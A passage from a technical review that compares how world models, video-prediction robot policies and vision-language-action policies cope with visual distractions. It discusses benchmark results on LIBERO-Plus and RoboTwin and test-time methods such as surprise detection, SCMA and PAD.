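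| What trains the encoder | Walker: plain | Static | Moving | Cheetah: plain | Static | Moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying actions, together with the policy | 948 | 932 | 913 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Inferring the action between two frames | 947 | 924 | 883 | 824 | 447 | 250 |
| Reconstructing the image | 932 | 529 | 294 | 543 | 194 | 228 |
| Predicting the next latent state | 59 | 23 | 33 | 155 | 27 | 13 |

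On the plain walker, reconstruction was almost as good as copying actions. With moving distractions, it lost two thirds of its score, while the encoders trained on actions lost almost nothing. The fairest comparison is between the middle two rows, since both encoders were frozen before policy training began. The action-based encoder scored higher in all six columns, but it led by only 22 points on the cheetah with moving distractions.

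Predicting the next latent state did very badly, even on plain images. This loss is essentially the first part of TD-MPC2's loss, without the reward and value terms. Ortiz and colleagues used a slowly changing copy of the encoder as the target to avoid the trivial solution, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep the information a policy needs. Predicting later states is therefore unlikely to make an agent robust on its own. The loss also needs rewards, actions or pixels to tie the latent state to something useful.

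Ortiz and colleagues also ran the probe that was missing from the 2022 experiment. They froze each encoder and trained one network to recover the image from its output and another to recover the body's true state. With distractions, the reconstruction-trained encoder gave the lowest image error but a high error on the body's state. The two action-based encoders gave the highest image errors and the lowest state errors, and they had discarded the background and the body's colour. The reconstruction-trained encoder used its capacity on the scenery, as the capacity argument predicts. The claim that reconstruction forces an encoder to keep the pose therefore fails in this experiment, which had distractions and a latent state of 64 numbers.

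These encoders were trained with varied distractions, so the ranking might be different with clean training images, where an encoder can't learn from the actions what to ignore. The encoders also weren't part of a full world model.

### The effect of the recordings

Another doubt about the 2022 experiment is that Offline DV2 learned from random recordings and DrQ+BC from skilled ones. The same benchmark helps address this because Ortiz and colleagues trained cloned policies on both expert and medium recordings and kept everything else the same.

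| Recordings | Cheetah: plain | Moving distractions | Retention above random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 861 | 329 | 38% |
| Medium | 460 | 417 | 91% |

The less skilled policy kept far more of its score and ended up ahead. Ortiz and colleagues expect that medium recordings cover more situations, so a mistake is less likely to take the agent somewhere unfamiliar. With the same encoder and loss, the recordings alone can change retention by as much as 53 percentage points. This effect can't fully explain the 2022 result, where DrQ+BC kept none of its score, but it makes comparisons across different recordings hard to trust.

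Varied recordings also helped when expert data was scarce. Ortiz and colleagues trained encoders to predict actions on large sets of mixed-quality recordings, then trained the policy on only 20 expert episodes. This worked better than training everything on the 20 episodes, especially with distractions. Adding the mixed recordings to the policy's training data made the policy worse, because it also copied the bad actions.

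### Memory and imagination

Memory and imagination are much less well tested. SAC+AE, ALDA, SMG and the cloned policies take three frames at a time as input, while DreamerV3 and HRSSM have a recurrent memory. No experiment here adds or removes the memory while keeping the losses the same, so it is unclear whether the pose information the memory supplies outweighs the errors it carries forward.

Dreamer's encoder learns from real frames, so learning in imagination can affect only the policy. It might still help, because imagined latent states differ slightly from those the encoder produces. The actor therefore learns to choose good actions from imperfect inputs, and small encoding errors at test time may do less harm. But the imagined states come from a model of the training scene, and an unfamiliar background can change the encoder's output in ways that never occur in imagination. Training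 one actor on imagined states and another on encoded real frames, with the same frozen encoder, would show whether imagination makes the policy more robust to distractions.

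## Video-prediction robot policies against vision-language-action policies

The dispute about world models resumed in 2026, this time over much larger robot policies. These policies learn dozens of tasks from recorded demonstrations, starting from networks already trained on internet data. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network trained on images and text and learns mainly to output actions. A world action model (WAM) starts from a network trained to generate video and learns to predict future observations as well as actions.

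### How each policy produces an action

Both kinds of policy take in camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. They output a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy looks again. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, write the difference as follows, with $h_t$ for the current state and $a_t$ for the actions:

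$$\text{VLA: } p(a_t \mid h_t) \qquad \text{WAM: } p(h_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t) \;\text{ or }\; p(h_{t+1}\mid h_t)\, g(a_t \mid h_t, h_{t+1})$$

A VLA predicts actions directly from the current observation. Some WAMs, such as Cosmos-Policy, generate future observations and actions together. Others, such as LingBot-VA, predict future observations first and then infer the actions that would lead to them.

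Many policies of both kinds generate actions by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded action $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the network $v$ learns the direction from the noise to the action:

$$L_{action} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert v(\tau a + (1-\tau)\varepsilon,\, \tau,\, h_t) - (a - \varepsilon)\rVert^2\big]$$

If the recorded action is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the correct direction is 1.0. At test time the policy starts from fresh noise and takes several small steps in the directions the network predicts.

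The only target in this loss is the recorded action, so a VLA is largely a behaviour-cloned policy with a more flexible output. But some VLAs also learn from other data, including π0.5, which most of these studies use for comparison and which also trains on image captions, questions about images and written plans.

A WAM also clones recorded actions, and adds a similar loss for future video. Neither kind of policy needs rewards, so this comparison differs from the one between DreamerV3 and DrQ-v2. The two kinds of policy differ in the prediction loss and the network they start from.

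Most WAMs predict the latent states of a video VAE that was trained to reconstruct video before robot training began and then kept frozen. The WAM's prediction targets therefore contain whatever information the VAE needed to reconstruct the scene, including the background.

### What the two benchmarks change

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. LIBERO-Plus repeats them in 10,030 altered episodes, with seven types of change: lighting, background textures, image noise such as blur and fog, camera position, object layout, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues built RoboTwin 2.0-Plus by applying the same seven types of change to 50 tasks for a two-armed robot.

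Changes in light, background, noise and camera position are visual distractions. A new layout adds irrelevant objects but also moves the target object, which changes the correct action. Starting positions and wording are separate problems, so the overall scores on both benchmarks measure more than robustness to visual distractions.

The benchmarks also differ in what the policies have seen in training. Policies tested on LIBERO-Plus normally learn the tasks from plain LIBERO demonstrations, so they have seen no distractions apart from the varied scenes in their pretraining data. RoboTwin's training set has 50 clean demonstrations per task and 500 with randomised clutter, lighting, textures and table height. For lighting and backgrounds, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus therefore tests at most whether policies trained with some distractions can handle new ones.

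### Scores by type of distraction

LingBot-VA scored 74.2% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus and π0.5 scored 58.6%, including the clean condition. Averaged over the seven changes alone, they scored 71.6% and 55.8%. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 led with 85.7%, against 82.2% for Cosmos-Policy and 80.3% for GE-Act, another WAM.

The next table gives each policy's success rate without distractions in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and the share of that rate it kept under each visual distraction. Random actions almost never complete tasks like these, so these shares need no correction for chance success.

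| Benchmark and policy | Kind | Clean | Light | Background | Noise | Camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboTwin: LingBot-VA | WAM | 92.1 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 31% |
| RoboTwin: MOTUS | Hybrid | 87.0 | 97% | 97% | 50% | 25% |
| RoboTwin: π0.5 | VLA | 78.4 | 63% | 91% | 83% | 58% |
| RoboTwin: X-VLA | VLA | 65.6 | 96% | 89% | 76% | 35% |
| LIBERO: Cosmos-Policy | WAM | 98.5 | 98% | 90% | 94% | 77% |
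| LIBERO: GE-Act | WAM | 94.4 | 101% | 91% | 96% | 64% |
| LIBERO: π0.5 | VLA | 96.9 | 100% | 98% | 93% | 78% |
| LIBERO: X-VLA | VLA | 98.1 | 90% | 98% | 64% | 24% |

LingBot-VA had its largest lead over π0.5 on RoboTwin under changed lighting. Its score fell from 92.1 on clean images to 89.0, while π0.5's fell from 78.4 to 49.6. But X-VLA kept 96% of its clean score under the same lighting, and π0.5 lost nothing under changed lighting on LIBERO-Plus. The drop therefore seems specific to this version of π0.5, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. For the other three policies, they used the developers' released checkpoints.

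VLAs did better than Cosmos-Policy when LIBERO-Plus changed the background. Cosmos-Policy scored 88.9, down from 98.5 without the changes, while π0.5 scored 94.6, down from 96.9. Zhang and colleagues found that the future images Cosmos-Policy generated stayed accurate under noise and changed lighting, and that the model removed the noise from the moving arm. Under some unusual backgrounds, the images were badly distorted and had the wrong colours, which probably leads to worse actions. Like the decoded walkers from 2022, these are selected examples, with no count of how often each result occurred.

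Camera changes hurt LingBot-VA far more than any other visual distraction. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus moves the head camera by up to 15% of its distance and 5 degrees about each axis, but not the two wrist cameras. LingBot-VA's score still fell from 92.1 to 28.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining is of limited use when the geometry of the view changes.

The training data are another possible explanation. RoboTwin's randomised demonstrations vary light, textures and clutter, and LingBot-VA kept at least 95% of its score when those changed. The demonstrations do not vary the camera. This fits the argument about varied training images, but doesn't explain why LingBot-VA coped fairly well with noise, which the demonstrations also lack.

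### Differences in pretraining

The policies had also been trained on very different data before either benchmark. LingBot-VA had trained on 16,000 hours of recordings from many kinds of robot, and GE-Act on 3,000 hours from one kind. π0.5 had trained on 400 hours of mobile manipulation, on recordings from other robots in many settings, and on web data. Cosmos-Policy had no robot data except the task demonstrations, but its video network had trained on internet-scale video that includes hand movements and driving.

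Zhang and colleagues argue that video pretraining makes a WAM robust with less work, while a VLA needs a large and varied robot dataset to match it. Their strongest support comes from LIBERO-Plus, where the WAM Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% without pretraining on robot trajectories, and OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA pretrained on 970,000 of them, scored 67.9%. However, other WAMs show that video pretraining does not guarantee this result.

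### Evidence that VLAs generalise better

*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that WAMs fit the training conditions more closely and VLAs generalise better to new ones. Its cleanest comparison is between StarVLA and Fast-WAM, neither of which had robot pretraining. Fast-WAM did better on plain LIBERO and on RoboTwin's clean scenes, but StarVLA did better on LIBERO-Plus, by 74.1% to 51.5%.

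The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Plus. The LingBot-VA figures come from *ResWAM* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Wang and colleagues.

| Policy | Kind | Light | Background | Noise | Camera | All seven changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarVLA | VLA | 95.7 | 95.7 | 73.0 | 52.5 | 74.1 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | 96.6 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
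| Fast-WAM | WAM | 78.2 | 53.7 | 37.7 | 16.4 | 51.5 |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 82.3 | 53.1 | 64.4 | 40.9 | 69.5 |
| OpenWAM-α | WAM | 97.0 | 87.1 | 39.8 | 33.8 | 69.2 |
| ImageWAM | WAM | 98.1 | 85.5 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 83.1 |

The two kinds of policy differ most consistently when the background changes. In the full comparison by Wang and colleagues, the six WAMs scored between 53.7% and 90.0% on changed backgrounds. Six of the seven VLAs scored between 91.6% and 97.7%, and only π0, an older model, scored lower. There is no such split under noise or camera changes, since ImageWAM scored higher than most of the VLAs on both.

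LingBot-VA's 53.1% on LIBERO-Plus is about 54% of the 98.5% its developers report on plain LIBERO. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, it kept 99% of its score when the backgrounds changed. The same policy design can therefore seem almost unaffected by new backgrounds on one benchmark and very fragile on another. The benchmarks use different robots and cameras, but an obvious possible cause is that the RoboTwin demonstrations had varied textures and the LIBERO ones did not.

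Wang and colleagues attribute the WAMs' weakness to errors that build up as a model predicts many frames ahead. ImageWAM, which predicts a single future frame, fits this explanation. But Fast-WAM did worst of the six even though it generates no future frames at test time. If long predictions hurt Fast-WAM, they must have done so during training, by affecting what the network learned to represent.

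### Whether more data closes the gap

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept one WAM design fixed and varied its pretraining. Each pretrained version received 600 hours of data, then learned the RoboTwin tasks from clean demonstrations only. Pretraining improved scores modestly in clean scenes and strongly in randomised ones. The version pretrained on 350 hours of first-person video filmed by people and 250 hours of robot recordings generalised better than the version pretrained on robot recordings alone.

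They conclude that enough varied data can fix either poor fit in VLAs or poor generalisation in WAMs. The controlled experiment supports this for WAMs, but the evidence for VLAs is a comparison of finished models that differ in many ways.

A large training set may still lack the variety a model needs. OpenWAM-α, the model that Wang and colleagues built from their findings, trained on about 6,400 hours but scored only 33.8% under camera changes and 39.8% under noise. They attribute this partly to a shortage of single-arm recordings, which came from two sources, one with fixed camera positions. ABot-M0.5, a WAM with a similar prediction target and far more single-arm data, reached 70.5% and 75.5%. The explanation is reasonable, but both it and the general argument about varied training images are weaker because they were proposed after the results were known.

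### Different scores for the same policy

The published scores disagree by more than the gap they are supposed to measure.

| LIBERO-Plus score | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 65.8 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 82.2 | 82.2 | 71.5 |

π0.5 leads Cosmos-Policy by 3.5 points in the first column and trails it by 5.7 in the last. Most of π0.5's loss comes from noise, where it scores 89.7% in one study and 48.0% in another, and from camera changes, where it scores 75.4% and 43.2%.

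Software may account for some of this. Zhang and colleagues mention a known performance gap between two implementations of the π models, and chose the better one. When they reran π0, it scored 61.0% under camera changes, compared with 13.8% in the original LIBERO-Plus results. The wording of the instructions may also contribute. The benchmark appends descriptions of the change to its official instructions, which could lower a policy's score for reasons unrelated to the visual input. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) removed these descriptions before testing.

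This makes comparisons between separately developed policies weak evidence, especially when their scores differ by only a few points. Studies that alter one policy and keep everything else fixed are more informative.

### Adding a prediction loss to one policy

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, did this in October with a VLA built on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language network. They trained it on plain LIBERO, with and without a loss for predicting the future:

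$$L = L_{action} + 0.1\,\big(1 - \cos(\hat z, z)\big)$$

Here $z$ holds the features that a frozen image encoder extracts from four later frames, up to 16 steps ahead, and $\hat z$ is the policy's prediction of $z$. The loss is 0 when the two point in the same direction.

All four tested ways of connecting the prediction to the policy raised the LIBERO-Plus score, from 71.8% to between 72.9% and 76.2%. The best version runs a second network beside the policy. This network refines the current image's features toward the future ones, and the action network has access to its intermediate results at every layer.

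The second network adds capacity, visual features and a new loss, so Ma and colleagues introduced these one at a time.

| Version | All seven changes | Background | Noise | Camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | 71.8 | 92.9 | 65.3 | 48.2 |
| With features of the current image | 72.5 | 93.3 | 67.0 | 49.9 |
| With the second network, no prediction loss | 73.6 | 93.6 | 69.1 | 56.5 |
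| Second network predicts current features | 74.0 | 92.7 | 69.0 | 55.2 |
| Second network predicts future features | 76.2 | 95.9 | 72.3 | 59.7 |

Predicting the future adds 2.2 points over predicting the present, half of the total gain of 4.4. Under camera changes, most of the improvement comes from the second network itself. Across three training runs, the plain policy averaged 71.4% and the best version 76.4%, which confirms the total gain. The intermediate versions have one result each, and the best version's runs had a standard deviation of 1.0, so the exact contribution of each change is uncertain.

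This is some of the best evidence in favour of world modelling, because the policies compared share the same demonstrations, starting network and training schedule, and the demonstrations contain none of the test distractions. The effect is modest, though, and much smaller than StarVLA's 22.6-point lead over Fast-WAM, which points in the other direction.

Results were less encouraging when Ma and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained the policies on clean RoboTwin scenes and tested them in scenes with randomised clutter and table height as well as light and textures.

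| Policy | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-based, actions only | 52.3 | 12.7 | 24% |
| Qwen-based, second network | 62.6 | 14.0 | 22% |
| π0.5, actions only | 69.1 | 46.4 | 67% |
| π0.5, second network | 71.3 | 49.7 | 70% |

Prediction made the Qwen-based policy better at the tasks but no more robust. Starting from π0.5 instead of Qwen3-VL made a far larger difference, with or without prediction. π0.5 has extensive robot pretraining, which Qwen3-VL lacks, but Ma and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in size, visual encoder and action network.

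The effect of the prediction loss also depends on how it is applied. One of the four designs applies it directly to the vision-language network's own image features. This design helped the Qwen-based policy on LIBERO-Plus, but it lowered π0.5's score in randomised RoboTwin scenes from 46.4% to 41.0%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the loss distorts features π0.5 has already learned. Reducing the loss's weight to a tenth made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

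### What the model predicts

Ma and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other prediction targets. WanVAE, a video VAE, provides latent states, the usual target in a WAM. DINOv3, a recent DINO image encoder, provides features learned without reconstructing pixels. The scores below are averages over the four designs.

| Prediction target | Plain LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.7 | 71.8 |
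| WanVAE | 98.0 | 71.6 |
| DINOv3 | 98.1 | 74.5 |

Both targets help equally in the training scenes, but only DINOv3 helps under unfamiliar conditions. An image VAE averaged 73.5% on LIBERO-Plus, better than WanVAE, so a reconstruction-trained target does not always cancel the benefit. In two of the designs, changing the target also changes the image features that the policy receives, so these averages do not completely isolate the effect of the loss.

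*What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* examines the same question in a WAM whose base version uses only VAE latents. On LIBERO-Plus, this version scored 94.3% under changed light, 66.6% under noise, 62.0% with changed backgrounds and 51.2% under camera changes. The researchers then attached DINOv3 features to the latents, so that the video network had to predict both. Success rose to 86.0% under noise, 83.9% with changed backgrounds and 64.2% under camera changes. The plain LIBERO score rose only from 97.9% to 98.4%, so the share of plain LIBERO success kept with changed backgrounds increased from 63% to 85%.

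The study tested separately whether the gain came from seeing DINOv3 features of the current image or from having to predict future ones. Adding only the current features raised the overall score from 74.7% to 76.5%, adding only the prediction raised it to 81.9%, and adding both raised it to 84.0%. Prediction therefore helps considerably here, provided the prediction target is suitable. The study trained one model per version, so its error bars show variation between repeated tests but not between training runs.

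Whether an encoder was trained by reconstruction does not by itself explain how suitable its features are. VC-1, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, raised the overall score to 82.5% and the background score to 82.0%, nearly as high as with DINOv3. A VAE has to preserve the visible details of an image so that its decoder can redraw them, whereas an encoder that fills in hidden regions has to infer what belongs there, which may teach it more about objects. That difference could matter more than whether the loss is computed on pixels. However, VideoMAE V2, which was trained to fill in missing parts of videos, reached only 68.0% with changed backgrounds.

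### Predicting only what changes

Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to the static parts of the scene. On LIBERO, the DINOv3 features of the current and future frames have an average cosine similarity of 0.96. A model that copied the current features would therefore reduce a cosine loss to 0.04, so its score on the prediction task would depend little on how well it predicted the robot's movement.

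Their policy, ResWAM, predicts the difference between the two sets of features:

$$\Delta_t = z_{t+H} - z_t$$

If a patch of wall has a feature value of 5 in both frames, the target is 0 where it would otherwise have been 5. If the gripper moves into a patch and changes its value from 5 to 2, the target is −3. The large targets are therefore concentrated on the arm and the objects it moves. (ResWAM starts from a vision-language network, so in the terms used here it is a VLA with a prediction loss, although Fan and colleagues call it a WAM.)

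ResWAM scored 81.1% on LIBERO-Plus in November, ahead of the 13 policies that Fan and colleagues compared it with. It scored 98.3% with changed backgrounds and 52.3% under camera changes. The background score is consistent with ResWAM's training target, which leaves out static scenery. But at test time the policy still receives the whole image, including the changed background, so any protection must come from what the network learned to attend to.

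The ablation doesn't test this directly, because Fan and colleagues ran it on RoboTwin with randomised scenes in the training data. Predicting changes gave 93.8%, predicting complete future features gave 90.9%, and predicting nothing gave 89.9%. The results show that the prediction target helps the policy learn, but not how much of the 98.3% comes from it, since the vision-language network and the DINOv3 features could also be responsible.

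### Imagining the future at test time

A WAM can use video prediction only as a training signal, or it can also generate future video before each chunk of actions. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Fast-WAM* and found that training on video improves control even when the robot does not generate future video before acting. Dreamer similarly does not run its decoder when it acts.

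Other experiments support this. Wang and colleagues varied the order in which their WAM finishes its video and its actions, and found no benefit from finishing the video first. One design from Ma and colleagues discards its predictor after training, yet still raised the LIBERO-Plus score from 71.8% to 74.1%. Their best design keeps its second network running, but uses intermediate features rather than a finished picture of the future.

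Letting the action network read from the video network improved skill on RoboTwin but left robustness unchanged. When Wang and colleagues blocked this connection during training, the policy scored 88.1% in clean scenes and 86.7% in randomised ones, compared with 93.0% and 91.8% with the connection open. In both cases, the policy kept between 98% and 99% of its clean-scene score in randomised scenes. However, the training data included randomised scenes, which left little robustness to gain.

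WAMs that skip imagining the future can still differ widely in how well they handle unfamiliar images. In *Faster-WAM*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) kept Fast-WAM's way of acting from the current frame but shrank the action network to a single layer, which gets the instruction and joint positions only through the video network. They argue that a large action network can overfit to the limited robot demonstrations and lose what the video network learned from much broader data. Faster-WAM scored 98.3% on plain LIBERO and 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 97.6% and 51.5% for Fast-WAM.

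Both are WAMs without robot pretraining, and neither generates future video when it acts. Yet their LIBERO-Plus scores differ by 26.8 points, more than most of the gaps between WAMs and VLAs. Faster-WAM also scores 8.8 points higher than LingBot-VA, which does generate future video. A policy's robustness evidently depends heavily on how its action network is attached, and comparisons of whole systems do not control for that.

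Skipping video generation saves a lot of time. In the setting that scored 74.2% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, LingBot-VA takes 5.2 seconds to produce each chunk of actions, about 83 times as long as π0.5. A faster setting for real robots takes 0.48 seconds, but Zhang and colleagues did not report its robustness.

### Results on real robots

The boldest claim for WAMs is in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reports that DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter policy, generalised more than twice as well as leading VLAs to new tasks and environments in real-robot experiments. New tasks require new actions, and new environments change the objects and their arrangement as well as the background. The result therefore covers much more than visual distractions and does not show how much of the advantage comes from handling unfamiliar images.

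Zhang and colleagues did not test DreamZero. Its released version was trained on a private dataset and would have needed retraining, which they considered too expensive, and it takes more than 15 minutes to warm up. As a result, there is no breakdown of its performance by light, background or camera position to compare with the other policies.

Smaller real-robot studies do not consistently favour WAMs. Fan and colleagues tested five policies on three single-arm tasks, with 30 trials per task. Fast-WAM succeeded in 50% of trials, π0.5 in 70% and ResWAM in 80%. Ma and colleagues found that adding prediction to their VLA raised its average success on four tasks from 45% to between 56% and 74%, depending on the design. Neither study deliberately changed the lighting, background or camera between training and testing, so the results mainly measure how well the policies learned the tasks.

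## Using the world model to detect or correct unfamiliar images

A world model may also help after training, if it keeps making predictions while the agent acts. A mismatch between a prediction and the next image suggests that something is unfamiliar, and further training can reduce this mismatch without rewards. DrQ-v2 has no equivalent, because its critic predicts only future reward, and the agent can't check that prediction once it stops receiving rewards.

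### Measuring surprise

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026), apply this idea to DreamerV3. They define surprise as the KL term from Dreamer's training objective, computed for each new image:

$$S_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

Training keeps it low on familiar images. In simulated driving and navigation, it rose with the amount of noise in the images.

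An agent with several sensors uses surprise to decide which ones to ignore:

1. It processes each sensor's input alone, with the others blanked out, and computes the surprise.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting with all the sensors on, it blanks them out one by one in that order and recomputes the surprise each time.
4. It acts from the latent state with the lowest surprise.

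With seven sensors, this takes at most 14 passes through the model, compared with 128 for trying every combination. Zollicoffer and colleagues also blank out random sensors during training, so that a missing input does not itself cause surprise.

When an agent has one camera and no other sensor to rely on, the method uses a different score. It reconstructs the image from a latent state inferred without the memory, then averages the absolute pixel error. If the error is more than five standard deviations above the average for clean images, the agent instead tries a reconstruction that the world model makes using the memory. If that also fails the check, the agent ignores the image and acts from the forecast latent state until an image passes.

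This version therefore needs only an encoder and a decoder to detect a bad image, but it needs the dynamics predictor to keep acting without the image. A model-free agent could also have an encoder and a decoder.

The five-standard-deviation threshold is a choice made by hand. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid one by flagging an image when it breaks this inequality, where $h_0$ is an empty memory:

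$$S_t \le \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,q(z_t \mid h_0,x_t)\big)$$

The right side measures how much the image alone helps the model infer the latent state. If the two divergences on the right are 10 and 3, the limit is 7, and a surprise of 2 is normal. If a strange image changes them to 12 and 8, the limit drops to 4, and a surprise of 9 triggers the alarm. This method only detects the change, so an operator or another algorithm has to decide what to do next.

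### Results by type of noise

With a single camera, the pixel-error method scored higher than plain DreamerV3, a median filter and HRSSM under every type of noise in a four-lane driving task. This shows that using surprise can improve a world-model agent, but the comparison didn't include a model-free agent.

An appendix to the 2025 version of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* replaces the pixel error with other rejection scores. The middle columns below give driving scores, with 75% of the frames corrupted, for one agent that rejected frames by KL surprise and another that used an image classifier trained to spot Gaussian noise. The last column, from a separate test, gives the quality of video generated by Cosmos, a large video-prediction model, without and with rejection.

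| Corruption | Driving: KL surprise | Driving: trained classifier | Cosmos video quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 242 | 572 | 0.767 → 0.810 |
| Colour fringing | 106 | −188 | 0.774 → 0.808 |
| Jitter in brightness or contrast | 72 | −466 | 0.719 → 0.812 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 | 0.726 → 0.809 |
| Blocked regions | 276 | 484 | 0.787 → 0.810 |

The classifier did better than surprise on the noise it had trained on and on blocked regions, but it failed badly on the other three types of noise, where surprise scored about 290 to 680 points higher. Surprise also kept the average driving score positive on all five types without any examples of the noise. The standard deviations are large, from 131 to 634 points, so only the biggest differences are reliable.

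In the tests with several sensors, at least one always worked normally. Glare was the easiest fault to handle, because the overexposed sensors were consistently the most surprising. Gaussian noise and jitter caused sharp drops in performance at some higher intensities.

Most of these corruptions resemble a faulty camera more than a new background. A new background affects every frame, so an agent that rejected the affected frames would have to act on forecasts alone, and these drift away from the real scene. In the single-camera tests, raising the share of corrupted frames did more harm than making the corruption stronger.

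### Cleaning the image with a frozen world model

*Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (SCMA; Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) uses the world model to repair images instead of rejecting them. SCMA first trains a Dreamer agent for a million steps in the plain scene, then freezes its world model and policy. It trains only two new networks on the distracted scene. A denoising network $m$ turns each distracted image $o^n_t$ into a clean-looking image $o_t = m(o^n_t)$, and a helper network is trained to reverse the change.

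The agent acts on the cleaned images and stores what happens. Training then minimises three errors:

$$L_{SCMA} = -\ln p(o_t \mid s_{\le t}, a_{<t}) \;-\; \ln q(o^n_t \mid o_t) \;-\; \ln p(r_t \mid s_{\le t}, a_{<t})$$

The first term is the frozen world model's error in redrawing the cleaned image from its latent states $s$. The decoder has only drawn the plain scene and can't redraw a street or a forest, so the denoising network learns to remove them. The second is the helper's error in restoring the distracted image, which stops the denoising network from producing a clean image unrelated to the real one. The third is the world model's error in predicting the reward.

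Zhou and colleagues left out the KL term because it made the reconstructions worse. SCMA's training signal therefore comes mostly from the decoder, and prediction contributes through the memory.

A denoised image can match the world model's expectations and still be wrong. Suppose the walker leans left in half the clean images and right in the other half. A denoising network that swapped the two would still produce realistic images in the right proportions, and the helper could undo the swap. Zhou and colleagues prove that image distributions alone can't rule out such swaps, and that $K$ equally likely images have $K!$ possible pairings. Rewards help when the swapped images have different rewards. Knowing the actions should also help, since a push to the right rarely produces a lean to the left.

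SCMA needs a lot of experience with the distractions. The main results use 100,000 steps for most distractions, 400,000 for background videos and 500,000 for Robosuite. With background videos, SCMA reached 90% of its final score after 10 episodes on walker-stand, 40 on walker-walk and 180 on cup-catch.

The table averages five Control Suite tasks. PAD is a model-free agent that adapts at test time.

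| Distraction | SCMA | SCMA without rewards | PAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background videos | 841 | 317 | 159 |
| Moving camera | 861 | 451 | 703 |
| New colours | 906 | 646 | 652 |
| A quarter of the image covered | 895 | 312 | 140 |
| Average | 876 | 432 | 413 |

When SCMA has access to rewards, the agent keeps at least 84% of its average clean score under video distractions. But an agent that still receives rewards could also continue its ordinary training, and the published tables include no agent that does so.

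The argument for world models is about the case without rewards, and in that case SCMA's average falls by half, to close to PAD's. Zhou and colleagues explain that rewards make the denoising network keep small features, such as the ball in cup-catch. That can't be the whole explanation, because the walker in walker-walk has a large body and the score on that task with videos also fell, from 722 to 129.

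Augmentation can achieve similar results without any test-time experience. SGQN, which trains on photo overlays, averaged 748 on the same videos. On walker-walk, SGQN scored 739, slightly more than SCMA with rewards, and Dr. G scored 782. SCMA has a clearer advantage when a quarter of the image is covered, because SGQN averaged only 276 in that test.

Correcting images with a world model can also help a model-free agent. Zhou and colleagues put a denoising network trained with Dreamer in front of SGQN, and SGQN's average on covered images rose from 276 to 519, still far below Dreamer's 895. They attribute Dreamer's higher score to its memory, which makes small denoising errors less harmful. Another possible reason is that the denoising network learned to produce images that suit Dreamer's encoder.

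In a test with a real robot arm, SCMA reduced the error in inferring actions from recorded images under three distractions, but closed only 10% to 33% of the gap to the error on undistracted images. The robot did not act on the images SCMA had cleaned.

### Adapting without a world model

PAD, which Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, built on SAC, gets its training signal from actions. An extra network $g$ looks at the encodings of two successive images and infers the action between them:

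$$L_{PAD} = \lVert a_t - g(f(x_t), f(x_{t+1})) \rVert^2$$

During training, the encoder $f$ learns from this loss and from rewards. At test time the agent receives no rewards, but it still has a record of the actions it took. After each step it makes one gradient update to $f$ and $g$, while the layers that choose the action stay fixed. Hansen and colleagues chose inferring actions over predicting the next encoding because the latter has a trivial solution.

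Adaptation raised the average score from 489 to 532 (9%) across nine tasks with new colours, and from 533 to 569 (7%) across eight tasks with background videos. These gains are much smaller than those from strong augmentation, but they grow with experience. When episodes on walker-walk ran ten times longer, the gain from adaptation rose from 62 to 168 points per 1,000 steps. When a real robot pushed a cube across a patterned tablecloth, adaptation raised its success rate from 64% to 88% over 25 trials, although the cloth also changed the friction.

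Adapting with a poorly chosen loss can make an agent much worse. In a maze game with new textures or lighting, adapting with the inverse-dynamics loss lowered the agent's score in all four tests; it fell from 166 to −508 when the ceiling was new. Training the agent to recognise how far an image had been rotated, instead of using the inverse-dynamics loss, made adaptation helpful in all four tests.

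PAD shows that test-time learning without rewards does not require a world model. The comparison with SCMA is also less fair to PAD than it appears. PAD's scores with new colours in that comparison are identical to those published by Hansen and colleagues, whose agent adapted within a single episode, while SCMA had 100,000 steps to adapt. Even so, SCMA without rewards did no better than PAD on new colours.

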